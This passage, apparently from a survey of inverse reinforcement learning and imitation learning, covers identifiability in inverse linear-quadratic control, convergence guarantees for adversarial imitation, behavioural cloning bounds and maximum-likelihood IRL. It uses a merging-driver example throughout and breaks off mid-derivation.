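If there are as many inputs as states, $B$ is invertible, so $S=0$ and $Q$ is unique. With fewer inputs, no positive definite $Q$ is identifiable. The matrices $S$ with $SB=0$ form a space of dimension $(n-m)(n-m+1)/2$. For the merging driver, with four state variables and one pedal, six of the ten degrees of freedom in $Q$ remain undetermined.

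An example from Zhang and Ringh can be read as a driving problem. Let $v$ be the error in relative speed and $g$ the error in the gap, with $v_{t+1}=v_t+u_t$ and $g_{t+1}=g_t+v_t$. A driver with cost $g^2+u^2$ uses $u=-1.25v-0.48g$, and so does a driver with cost $\alpha v^2+2\alpha vg+g^2+u^2$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The extra terms equal $\alpha(g_{t+1}^2-g_t^2)$, so they add up to $-\alpha g_0^2$ under any controls that bring the gap error to zero.

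These costs predict different gains once the dynamics change. If the gap error instead grows by $2v$ per step, the first driver's gains become 1.57 on speed and 0.35 on the gap, while the cost with $\alpha=1$ predicts 1.62 and 0.38. The difference is small because $Q'$ must stay positive semidefinite, which prevents $\alpha$ from exceeding 1. The potential in the two-state example with the barrier had no such limit.

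*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies a controller that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first action and plans again. Its policy is affine, so exact observations can determine at most $m(n+1)$ cost parameters, or $mn$ if the cost has no linear terms. For the merging driver's pedal, $mn$ is four. Predicting actions requires less information than identifying the cost, because any two costs that reproduce the observed actions also produce the same actions throughout the affine hull of the observed states (the smallest flat set containing them). Observing the driver's actions at five states in general position therefore determines the action at every state, as long as the dynamics and planning horizon stay the same. If $Q$ and $R$ are known and only the linear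 terms are missing, one exact observation is enough.

### Deadlines, noise and unknown dynamics

A finite horizon can remove the shaping ambiguity. In *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018) consider $N$ time points with $R=I$ and no cost on the final state. The sequence of closed-loop matrices determines $Q$ uniquely if $(A,B)$ is controllable, $A$ is invertible, $B$ has full column rank and $N\ge n+2$.

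The proof works backwards from the last time point, where the value matrix is zero under both candidate costs. One step earlier, the two value matrices differ by exactly $\Delta Q=Q'-Q$. Equal gains require $B^\top\Delta Q=0$ there, then $B^\top A^\top\Delta Q=0$ a step earlier, and so on. By controllability, only $\Delta Q=0$ satisfies all of these equations. In the driving example, the extra cost now adds up to $\alpha(g_N^2-g_1^2)$, and the driver can influence $g_N$. A driver who cares only about the gap does nothing in her last two decisions, because a change of speed would affect the gap too late to change her cost. With $\alpha>0$, she still acts in the first of those two decisions.

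With exact data, $n$ trajectories are enough to recover $Q$ if their second-to-last states are linearly independent. With zero-mean measurement noise of finite variance, Zhang, Umenberger and Hu choose the $Q$ whose predicted trajectories have the smallest squared distance from the recorded ones. They prove that this estimate is consistent, meaning it converges in probability to the true $Q$ as the number of trajectories grows. The theorem requires known dynamics without random disturbances, starting states that vary in every direction, and a known bound on $Q$. It establishes reward recovery in a continuous state space but gives no convergence rate. It also applies only to the global minimiser, which their general-purpose nonlinear solver may not find.

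Two later papers replace the fit with a convex program, so every local minimum is global. Zhang and Ringh (2021), in *Inverse linear-quadratic discrete-time finite-horizon optimal control for indistinguishable homogeneous agents*, prove identifiability and consistency even when the data are snapshots of a group that don't show which agent moved where. Zhang and Ringh (2022), in *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, allow random disturbances, measurement noise and a random horizon. For the infinite horizon, the 2023 paper also has a convex estimator, which uses noisy states, the dynamics and the noise covariances. The estimated gain, and so the policy, provably converges, but convergence to $Q$ can't be guaranteed because $Q$ is usually not identifiable in the infinite-horizon case.

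In continuous time with a finite horizon, the gain $K(t)$ varies over time, and this variation provides information about the cost. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the learner knows the dynamics, the gain at every moment, $Q$ and the final cost, and proves that $R$ is then unique if and only if the rows of $K(t)$ are linearly independent over the interval.

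A varying gain also helps a learner who doesn't know the dynamics. In the scalar example over an infinite horizon, a learner who sees states and actions can infer only that $K=0.5$ and $a-0.5b=0.5$. Both $a=b=1$ and $a=0.8$, $b=0.6$ satisfy this, but the inferred $q/r$ is 0.5 for the first pair and 1 for the second. With a deadline and no final cost, the last four gains are 0.49, 0.45, 0.33 and 0. Because the last gain is 0, the state moves to $ax$ at the final step, so the learner can compute $a$ from that step and then $b$ from any earlier one.

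*Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues, 2025) finds the same kind of ambiguity when the learner has only noisy, partial measurements of the state. In this setting, infinite-horizon data identify the closed-loop dynamics (up to a change of coordinates) but not $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$ separately. Measuring the actions or using a finite horizon reduces this ambiguity.

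Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, give conditions under which exact trajectories determine all four matrices. They fix the trace of $R$ and assume that the final cost is a known multiple of $Q$. If the final cost is free and there are fewer inputs than states, the shaping ambiguity returns, because a change in the final cost can offset the shaping term's value at the final time. Three computable numbers measure how varied the states are, how much the gain varies in each input direction, and how strongly a change in cost affects behaviour. Yu and colleagues also derive finite-sample error bounds for noisy measurements, but these bounds loosen rapidly as any of the three numbers approaches zero.

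### Gradient steps on the policy and the cost

Consistency theorems leave open how an algorithm that updates a policy and a cost in turn behaves along the way. Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, analyse one for the infinite-horizon regulator. Let $\Sigma_K$ be the expected sum of $x_tx_t^\top$ under gain $K$. The expected cost is then

$$C(K;Q,R)=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_KQ)+\mathrm{tr}(K\Sigma_KK^\top R),$$

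which is linear in $Q$ and $R$, so the second moments of states and actions play the part of feature expectations. The algorithm looks for a saddle point of

$$\min_K\max_{(Q,R)\in\Theta}\;C(K;Q,R)-C(K_E;Q,R)-\psi(Q,R),$$

where $K_E$ is the expert's gain, $\Theta$ is a convex set of allowed costs and $\psi$ is a strongly convex penalty. It alternates between a gradient step that lowers the cost of the current policy and one that changes $Q$ and $R$ to favour the expert, followed by a projection onto $\Theta$. This is a special case of adversarial imitation.

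The analysis is hard because $C$ is not convex in $K$ and is infinite if $K$ fails to stabilise the system. To handle the non-convexity, Cai and colleagues use a 2018 result by Fazel and colleagues, which bounds a policy's excess cost by a constant times the squared norm of the gradient. A policy with zero gradient is therefore optimal. To keep the cost finite, they make the cost steps small relative to the policy steps. The current policy's cost then stays below a fixed bound, so every policy the algorithm produces stabilises the system.

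With suitable step sizes and a strong enough penalty, the iterates converge to the unique saddle point from any stabilising start. The squared norm of the projected gradient falls below $\varepsilon$ within $O(1/\varepsilon)$ iterations. If the limiting cost lies in the interior of $\Theta$ and the Riccati equation is non-degenerate there, convergence is eventually linear, with a combined distance to the saddle point shrinking by a fixed factor at every iteration. The analysis uses exact gradients and the expert's exact second moments, so it doesn't account for estimation error.

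According to the abstract, the saddle point recovers the globally optimal policy and reward. Cai and colleagues' proof that its policy equals $K_E$ covers only the case $\psi=0$, but their uniqueness result relies on the penalty $\psi$ being strongly convex. At an interior saddle point, the objective's derivative with respect to $Q$ is zero, so $\Sigma_{K^*}-\Sigma_{K_E}=\nabla_Q\psi$, and a similar equation holds for $R$. If $K^*=K_E$, both derivatives of $\psi$ are zero. The learned policy therefore matches the expert's only if the expert's policy is optimal for the cost that minimises $\psi$.

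In the scalar example, suppose the starting deviation is 1 and the penalty is $0.5\big((q-1)^2+(r-1)^2\big)$. The expert's gain is 0.5 and the optimal gain for the penalty's centre is 0.62. The saddle point lies between them, with a gain of 0.58 and weights of about $q=0.88$ and $r=1.08$. The theorem requires a much stronger penalty. With a squared penalty centred in $\Theta$, its conditions force the learned $q$ and $r$ to within 0.2% of the centre, whatever the expert does. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may also converge with a weaker penalty. The theorem establishes convergence to a regularised compromise, and under its conditions that compromise can be almost entirely the designer's initial guess.

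### What other continuous problems lack

These identifiability results depend heavily on the assumption that the expert's cost has no cross term. Suppose the driver's true cost is $(u+0.5x)^2$. Her gain is 0.5, so the learner infers $q/r=0.5$, which matches her behavior exactly. When the pedal becomes half as effective, the learner predicts a gain of 0.59, but her gain stays at 0.5. With a general reward class, the learner faces both this ambiguity and the ambiguity from every form of shaping.

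The Riccati equation exists because linear dynamics turn a quadratic value function into another quadratic. If the driver's state instead follows $x_{t+1}=x_t-0.1x_t^3+u_t$, one step of the Bellman equation turns $px^2$ into a polynomial of degree six, and the next step generally doesn't produce a polynomial. The learner then has to approximate the value function, which brings back approximation error.

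Even with just a limit on the pedal, the closed form no longer holds. If $u$ must lie between $-1$ and 1, the driver with gain 0.5 follows her linear rule only for deviations up to 2. At a deviation of 10, she and drivers with gains of 0.4 or 0.6 all press the pedal as far as it goes, so her action gives the learner an inequality instead of an equation. A learner who has seen only small deviations would predict $u=-5$ at that point, which is outside the pedal's range.

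## Adversarial imitation: convergence of the policy under function approximation

The alternating policy and reward updates that Cai and colleagues analysed for the regulator don't require a Riccati equation, so they can also be used for the many control problems that lack one. Ho and Ermon proposed the general method in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The learner never solves a planning problem completely, and in practice neural networks usually represent both the policy and the reward. In 2020, Chen and colleagues showed only that such updates approach a stationary point. Later theorems guarantee that the policy reaches the expert's performance, with bounds that do not depend on the number of states.

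### The largest gap over a class of rewards

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, write the problem as

$$\min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;J(\pi^E;r)-J(\pi;r)-\kappa\,\psi(r),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is a class of rewards and $\psi$ is an optional penalty with weight $\kappa$. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a discriminator that separates its output from real examples. Here the policy is the generator and the reward is the discriminator. Without the penalty, the inner maximum is the $\mathcal R$-distance,

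$$\mathbb D_{\mathcal R}(\pi^E,\pi)=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J(\pi^E;r)-J(\pi;r)\big].$$

If $\mathcal R$ contains the expert's reward, this number is an upper bound on the performance gap. It can be zero or negative for a policy that outperforms the expert, so it isn't strictly a distance.

The choice of $\mathcal R$ connects GAIL to older methods, as Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning*. For linear rewards with weights in the Euclidean unit ball, $\mathbb D_{\mathcal R}$ is the distance between feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng minimise. If the weights are instead nonnegative and sum to one, minimising $\mathbb D_{\mathcal R}$ gives the game of Syed and Schapire.

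A larger reward class gives a stronger guarantee, but in a continuous space the class can't be too large. Suppose it contains every bounded reward, including one that equals 1 at the demonstrated state-action pairs and 0 everywhere else. The demonstrations earn the highest possible return under this reward, while a policy whose states follow a continuous distribution earns zero, even if it copies the expert perfectly and however many demonstrations there are. If the class contains only rewards with bounded slope, the error shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows, but with four state variables the rate is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many demonstrations. For linear rewards with a fixed number of features, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$.

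### A regret argument without a state count

The convergence proofs treat training as a repeated game between the policy and the reward. A player's regret is the amount by which the best fixed choice in hindsight would have beaten the choices it made. Zhang and colleagues split the gap into the two players' regrets, as does *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The argument is easiest to follow with exact Q-functions, finitely many actions, and linear rewards $r=w\cdot\phi$ with $\lVert w\rVert_2\le1$ and $\lVert\phi\rVert_2\le1$.

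Let $\pi_k$ and $r_k=w_k\cdot\phi$ be the policy and reward in round $k$, and let $g_k=\mu_E-\mu(\pi_k)$ be the difference in feature expectations. For any other reward $r=w\cdot\phi$ in the class,

$$J(\pi^E;r)-J(\pi_k;r)=\big[J(\pi^E;r_k)-J(\pi_k;r_k)\big]+(w-w_k)\cdot g_k.$$

The bracket depends on how well the policy performs under the current reward, and the last term depends on how well the current reward separates the expert from the learner.

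For the bracket, the proofs use the performance difference lemma. With $Q_k$ for the Q-function of $\pi_k$ under $r_k$,

$$J(\pi^E;r_k)-J(\pi_k;r_k)=\frac1{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^E}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi^E(a\mid s)-\pi_k(a\mid s)\big)Q_k(s,a)\Big].$$

The states come from the expert's occupancy measure $d^E$, but the Q-function is the learner's. The learner then makes actions with high Q-values more likely, setting $\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)$ proportional to $\pi_k(a\mid s)\exp(\alpha Q_k(s,a))$. Hoeffding's lemma shows that in every state

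$$\alpha\sum_a(\pi^E-\pi_k)Q_k\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E\Vert\pi_k)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E\Vert\pi_{k+1})+\frac{\alpha^2}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Whenever the expert's actions are much better than the learner's, the update moves the learner closer to the expert. In the sum over $K$ rounds, all the divergences cancel except the first and last. If the first policy is uniform, its divergence from the expert is at most $\log|A|$. With the best step size $\alpha$, the bracket therefore averages at most $\sqrt{2\log|A|/K}/(1-\gamma)^2$.

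The reward follows the gradient: $w_{k+1}$ is the projection of $w_k+\eta g_k$ onto the unit ball. Expanding the squared distance to $w$ gives

$$(w-w_k)\cdot g_k\le\frac{\lVert w-w_k\rVert^2-\lVert w-w_{k+1}\rVert^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert g_k\rVert^2,$$

which cancels over the rounds in the same way. Starting from $w_1=0$, the average is at most $2/((1-\gamma)\sqrt K)$. The learner outputs the mixture $\bar\pi$ of all its policies, and

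$$\mathbb D_{\mathcal R}(\pi^E,\bar\pi)\le\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big(\frac{\sqrt{2\log|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

With three actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and a tolerance of 5, this requires about nine million rounds. Syed and Schapire's game required 56,000 rounds in the earlier calculation with 15 features, but each of those involved solving a planning problem, while each round here only involves evaluating one policy.

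The bound contains the number of actions but not the number of states. If actions are continuous and the expert is deterministic, the first divergence is infinite. In part of their analysis, Liu and colleagues replace $\log|A|$ with the logarithm of the action space's volume, which is a valid bound only if the expert's policy has nonnegative entropy.

### Where the value estimates have to be accurate

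In a continuous space the learner must estimate $Q_k$, and this causes most of the difficulty. Applying the performance difference lemma requires accurate estimates at the states the expert visits, but the learner collects its data with its own policy, which may never reach those states.

The 2020 theorem of Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming a bound on the density ratio between the expert's occupancy measure and that of every policy the algorithm produces. If the expert spends 10% of her time in a region where the current policy spends 0.001%, that region alone contributes about 32 to their measure of the ratio. If the policy never enters the region, the ratio is infinite. The bound has to hold from the first round, when the policy is still uniform.

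Under this assumption the theorem covers continuous states, with two-layer neural networks of width $m$ representing the policy, the reward and the Q-function. The weights of a very wide network barely move from their random starting values during training, so the network is almost linear in its weights and the regret argument nearly applies. The expected $\mathcal R$-distance after $T$ rounds is of order $1/\sqrt T$, plus a bias proportional to $\kappa$ from the penalty. However, the width has to grow like $T^6$ and the number of samples per round like $T$. Halving the $1/\sqrt T$ term therefore takes four times as many rounds and 4,096 times the width. For $T=100$ the width is of order $10^{12}$, ignoring constants.

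In 2022 Viano and colleagues assumed a linear MDP instead. In each round, their algorithm updates the reward and value together by maximising a single concave function of both, then updates the policy with a softmax. It needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ demonstrations and $\epsilon^{-5}$ environment transitions to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the expert. This result still assumes exploration, meaning that under every policy the algorithm produces, the features must vary in every direction by at least a fixed amount $\beta$. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024), in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, point out that a deterministic policy easily violates this condition when each state-action pair has its own feature. Moreover, $\beta$ is at most $1/d$ for $d$ features and enters the bound as $\beta^{-6}$, which is at least 15.6 billion for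 50 features.

### Optimism and pessimism

Adding optimism to the algorithm makes the exploration assumption unnecessary. Liu and colleagues study tasks with $H$ steps and transition probabilities of the form $\phi(s,a,s')\cdot\theta_h$, where the features $\phi$ are known and the $d$ coefficients in $\theta_h$ are unknown for each step $h$. Their online algorithm adds a bonus $\Gamma$ to the estimated Q-value of any state-action pair whose outcome is still uncertain.

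Let $\hat Q$ be the estimated Q-function and let $\iota=r+\mathbb E[\hat V(s')]-\hat Q$ be its error in the Bellman equation. Using estimated rather than exact Q-functions adds to the policy's regret the sum of $\iota$ along the expert's trajectory minus its sum along the learner's. The bonus ensures that $-2\Gamma\le\iota\le0$ with high probability. The expert's sum is then never positive, so errors at states that only the expert visits can't increase the regret. Subtracting the learner's sum adds at most $2\Gamma$ per step, and $\Gamma$ shrinks as the learner gathers data on the states it visits.

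After $K$ episodes and $N$ demonstrations, the average gap is of order

$$\frac{H^2d^{3/2}}{\sqrt K}+\frac{H^{3/2}d}{\sqrt N},$$

up to logarithmic factors. No coverage condition appears.

The offline version uses a fixed log of non-expert data and subtracts $\Gamma$ instead of adding it. The error now lies between 0 and $2\Gamma$, so the learner's sum does not loosen the bound and the expert's sum adds at most $2\Gamma$ per step. The log therefore has to cover only what the expert does. Demonstrations alone can serve as the log, but this requires about $H^4d^3/\epsilon^2$ of them. A separate log of that size lowers the number of demonstrations to about $H^3d^2/\epsilon^2$. With $H=20$ and $d=50$, the learner needs about a thousandth as many demonstrations, but non-expert data has to replace nearly all of those removed.

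The transition law in these results has finitely many unknown coefficients, but in a linear MDP it can have infinitely many because the distributions it mixes are unknown. For linear MDPs, the 2024 algorithm of Viano and colleagues works without the exploration assumption and needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ transitions with an infinite horizon, or $\epsilon^{-2}$ trajectories with a finite one.

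Optimistic exploration is harder with an infinite horizon because each value estimate feeds into the next, so large bonuses can compound without limit. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) adds a fictitious absorbing state with the highest possible reward. In the learner's model, the more uncertain a state-action pair is, the more likely it is to lead to this state. For very uncertain pairs, this replaces the inflated estimate with the largest value any policy could achieve. The regret then grows like the square root of the number of transitions, even if an adversary changes the reward between episodes. A reward player is such an adversary, so this bound covers the policy's part of the regret argument. Combined with gradient steps on the reward, the method reduces the number of transitions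 to order $\epsilon^{-2}$ with an infinite horizon too.

### A critic in place of the reward

The performance difference lemma also leads to a method that needs no environment at all. Only the expert's states appear in it, and the learner knows its own action probabilities. The one unknown is the learner's Q-function. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, replace it with the worst case over a class $\mathcal Q$:

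$$J(\pi^E;r^E)-J(\pi;r^E)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^E}\Big[Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)Q(s,a')\Big].$$

In each round, SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning) uses the demonstrations to pick the maximising $Q$, then applies the same softmax update as before. It assumes that every policy's Q-function under the true reward is linear in $d$ known features, as in a linear MDP. The expert can follow any policy, including one that depends on the whole history. On the order of $d/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ demonstrations are enough for a performance gap of $\epsilon$.

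For a general class $\mathcal Q$, the rate worsens to $\epsilon^{-4}$. The policy in round $k$ depends on the sum of all earlier Q-functions. In the linear case this sum still has $d$ coefficients, but in general the set of possible policies grows with every round, and the sampling error has to be small for all of them.

Moulin and colleagues state the theorem for finite state spaces "too large to be enumerated", and the number of states does not appear in the bound. They tested a neural-network version on three control tasks with continuous states, where it did about as well as the established method IQ-Learn and better than cloning. That version takes single gradient steps where the theorem requires an exact maximum, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

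### Why the final reward is uninformative

None of these theorems bounds the error in the learned reward. When the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, $J(\pi^E;r)-J(\pi;r)$ is zero for every reward $r$ in the class, so every reward gives the reward player the same payoff.

Suppose the driver makes a single decision, accelerating 70% of the time and braking otherwise. The reward is $w$ for accelerating and 0 for braking, and the learner accelerates with probability $q$. The payoff is $w(0.7-q)$, which is zero at $q=0.7$ for every $w$. If the two updates of the regret argument start from $w=0$ and $q=0.5$ with equal and very small step sizes, $(q,w)$ follows a closed loop, with $q$ between 0.50 and 0.86 and $w$ between −0.41 and 0.41. Over a full loop $q$ averages exactly 0.7, so the mixture matches the driver, as the theorem guarantees. But $w$ is negative half the time, and if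 the driver is soft-optimal with $\lambda=1$, it never reaches her true $w$, which is $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$.

If she always accelerates, $w$ does converge, in the same small-step limit, to about $1.18\sqrt{\eta/\alpha}$, provided this is below 1. Its sign is right, but its size depends on the step sizes.

Averaging the rewards over the rounds gives a slightly better result. If the policy's regret is small against every competitor, not just the expert, then the expert is nearly optimal under the average reward. But the expert is also optimal under the zero reward, which is the average in the 70% example.

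The same problem is more visible in SPOIL's critic. Its weight vector points along the remaining feature difference, like the weights in Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, but has a fixed length. As the feature match improves, sampling noise therefore makes up more of the vector.

A recovered reward can still be useful. In 2022 Viano and colleagues trained on a gridworld and then swapped the effects of the actions. The recovered cost led to an optimal policy in the new environment, while the imitating policy failed. Viano and colleagues do not expect the recovered cost to transfer in general, because their method does not address reward shaping. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the GAIL theorems leave out the expert's reward. A sharper proof would not change this, because it is a property of the unregularised game.

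### What an entropy term or a penalty selects

With an entropy bonus on the policy and $\lambda=1$, the learner's best reply to $w$ is to accelerate with probability $e^w/(1+e^w)$. The reward update raises $w$ when it is below 0.85, because the learner then accelerates too rarely, and lowers it when it is above. The true value is therefore the only fixed point, and with small steps the updates spiral in towards it. When the learner's policy matches the expert's, the reward player's payoff still doesn't depend on $w$, but the policy now stays there only under a reward that makes the expert's policy soft-optimal.

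In general, this selects a compatible reward from the class, and only up to potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the resulting loss is closely related to likelihood, which makes the reward estimable. But if no reward in the class makes the expert soft-optimal, the bonus keeps the learner from matching the expert. For example, if the driver always accelerates and $w$ can't exceed 1, the learner accelerates at most 73% of the time.

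With a strictly convex penalty on the reward instead, the selected reward at a perfect match is the penalty's minimiser, whatever the expert did, because the gap is zero for every reward. In the 70% example with penalty $0.05\,w^2$ and no entropy bonus, the saddle point has $q=0.7$ and $w=0$. Adding the entropy bonus moves it to about $w=0.58$ and $q=0.64$, where neither the reward nor the policy is right. The penalty had the same effect in the linear-quadratic case.

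### Cloning without counting states

Behavioural cloning needs neither an environment nor a reward class. For finite state spaces, Rajaraman and colleagues used a counting argument to prove a performance gap of order $|S|H^2/N$. Liu and colleagues argue that such an analysis fails in continuous spaces once there are two or more steps, because states never repeat. This is true of the counting argument, but cloning may still work. An image classifier can generalise even when no photograph repeats, if its class of functions is limited.

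Foster, Block and Misra made this precise in 2024, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They choose the policy with the highest likelihood (equivalently, the lowest log loss) from a class $\Pi$ that contains the expert's. For a finite class the proof is short. Let $P^\pi$ be the distribution of trajectories under $\pi$, and let $D^2$ be its squared Hellinger distance from the expert's distribution $P^E$. On a trajectory $\tau$ drawn from the expert,

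$$\mathbb E\Big[\sqrt{P^\pi(\tau)/P^E(\tau)}\Big]=1-\tfrac12D^2\le e^{-D^2/2}.$$

The transition probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the learner doesn't have to know them. For $n$ independent trajectories the expectations multiply. By Markov's inequality and a union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every policy in the class satisfies

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{P^\pi(\tau_i)}{P^E(\tau_i)}\le-\frac{nD^2}{2}+\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

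For the most likely policy the left-hand side is at least zero, because the expert's policy was also available. Its squared distance is therefore at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. If returns lie between 0 and $G$, the performance gap is at most

$$G\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Infinite classes need a covering number in place of $|\Pi|$. The number of states plays no part.

The earlier driving calculation had returns of up to 100, a tolerance of 5 and $\delta=0.05$. For the same values and a policy class with 15 parameters, each with 100 possible settings, $|\Pi|=10^{30}$ and the bound requires about 58,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's bound was 77,000 for 15 features and Syed and Schapire's was 51,000, and both methods also need the transition law or a simulator.

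### What access to the environment adds

Viano and colleagues (2024) justify interaction with the environment partly by how their error bound depends on the horizon. Their bound grows with the square of the horizon, while the behavioral cloning bound they quote grows with the fourth power. The log-loss analysis of behavioral cloning also gives the square, so their method no longer has this advantage. The table leaves out constants and most logarithms.

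| Result | Demonstrations | Other data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, online | $H^3d^2/\epsilon^2$ | $H^4d^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes | Transition law with $d$ unknowns per step |
| Liu and colleagues, offline | $H^3d^2/\epsilon^2$ | $H^4d^3/\epsilon^2$ logged trajectories | The same, and a log that covers the expert |
| Viano and colleagues, 2022 | $d/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ | $d^2/(\beta^6(1-\gamma)^9\epsilon^5)$ transitions | Linear MDP, every policy explores all features |
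| Viano and colleagues, 2024 | $d/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ | $d^3/((1-\gamma)^8\epsilon^4)$ transitions | Linear MDP |
| Moulin and colleagues, SPOIL | $d/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ | None | Every policy's Q-function linear in $d$ features |
| Foster and colleagues, cloning | $H^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\epsilon^2$ | None | Expert's policy in $\Pi$ |

The clearest difference is that cloning needs a policy class that contains the expert's policy, while the adversarial methods need a reward class that contains her reward, along with some structure in the environment. Moulin and colleagues argue that the first assumption is often implausible for people, whose behaviour drifts over time and depends on things the state doesn't record. For example, a driver may merge more aggressively when she is late. Rohatgi and colleagues showed in 2025 that when the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, using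 offline data to find the closest policy in Hellinger distance can be computationally intractable. Adversarial methods avoid this difficulty because they only have to match the expert's average features.

A test on a random linear MDP with 500 states, 1,000 actions and seven features shows the effect of the policy class. SPOIL did well whether the expert was a seven-parameter policy or a three-layer neural network. Cloning did much worse with the network, even though its policy class contained the expert. Moulin and colleagues add that the reverse is not unusual, and that cloning should do better than SPOIL when the environment is more complex than the policy.

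SPOIL also shows that avoiding assumptions about the expert doesn't require access to an environment. Its bound requires $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as many demonstrations as the 2024 bound for linear MDPs, or 10,000 times as many at $\gamma=0.99$. Both are upper bounds, so part of that factor may come from the analysis.

The case for interaction is stronger when actions are continuous, because a learner that can try actions may find out which of the two systems in Simchowitz and colleagues' examples it controls. The guarantees for linear MDPs and for wide networks assume finitely many actions, so they don't show how much interaction would help with continuous actions.

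## Maximum-likelihood algorithms: convergence of the reward parameters

In the last section's driving example, the updates with an entropy bonus had only one fixed point, at the driver's true reward. Maximum-likelihood methods extend this idea to problems with many steps. They search for the reward whose soft-optimal policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability. Their convergence theorems cover the reward parameters as well as the policy. The temperature $\lambda$ is 1 throughout this section.

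### From maximum entropy to maximum likelihood

Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008, and Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey adapted it to random transitions in 2010. Many policies can match the expert's feature expectations, and the method picks the one with the most entropy:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\mathcal H_\pi(s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mu(\pi)=\mu_E.$$

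In the earlier two-lane example, a driver following Abbeel and Ng's algorithm tossed a coin once and then stayed in the chosen lane. If the driver can choose either lane at every step, following the maximum-entropy policy means tossing the coin at every step.

Let $\theta$ be the vector of Lagrange multipliers for the constraints. For fixed $\theta$, the policy that maximises the Lagrangian is the soft-optimal policy for the reward $\theta\cdot\phi$, so the multipliers are reward weights. The inner loop of the standard algorithm solves the soft planning problem for the current $\theta$, and the outer loop moves $\theta$ in the direction $\mu_E-\mu(\pi_\theta)$. Each reward update therefore requires a complete planning run.

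Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, state the problem for any parametrised reward $r_\theta$:

$$\max_\theta\;L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad\pi_\theta\text{ soft-optimal for }r_\theta.$$

Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning is a bilevel problem, because evaluating the outer objective requires solving an inner problem. For linear rewards, it is provably the Lagrangian dual of the maximum-entropy problem.

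The gradient of $L$ has a simple form. By the softmax formula and the soft Bellman equation,

$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_\theta(s')\mid s,a]-V_\theta(s).$$

Along the expert's trajectories the values cancel in expectation, except at the start:

$$L(\theta)=J(\pi^E;r_\theta)-\mathbb E[V_\theta(s_0)].$$

$V_\theta(s_0)$ is the largest entropy-regularised return that any policy can achieve. A small change in $\theta$ also changes the best policy, but this has no first-order effect on the maximum. The derivative of $V_\theta(s_0)$ is therefore the derivative of the return with the policy held fixed, and

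$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For the driver who faces a single decision and accelerates 70% of the time, the gradient is $0.7-e^w/(1+e^w)$, which is zero at her true reward, $w\approx0.85$.

When transitions are random, the next values recorded in a finite sample don't average exactly to the expected ones, so the sample version of this formula is the gradient of an objective that differs slightly from the sample likelihood.

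### One policy step per reward step

Zeng and colleagues remove the inner loop. Each iteration of their algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy $\pi_k$ under the current reward, and set $\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)$ proportional to its exponential.
2. Draw one trajectory from the expert and one from $\pi_{k+1}$.
3. Add up the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory, and move $\theta$ by $\alpha$ times the expert's sum minus the learner's.

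The learner's trajectory should come from $\pi_{\theta_k}$, the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, but the algorithm has only $\pi_{k+1}$. The proof has to show that the policy doesn't fall too far behind. Let $e_k$ be the largest difference between the current policy's soft Q-values and the optimal ones. Then

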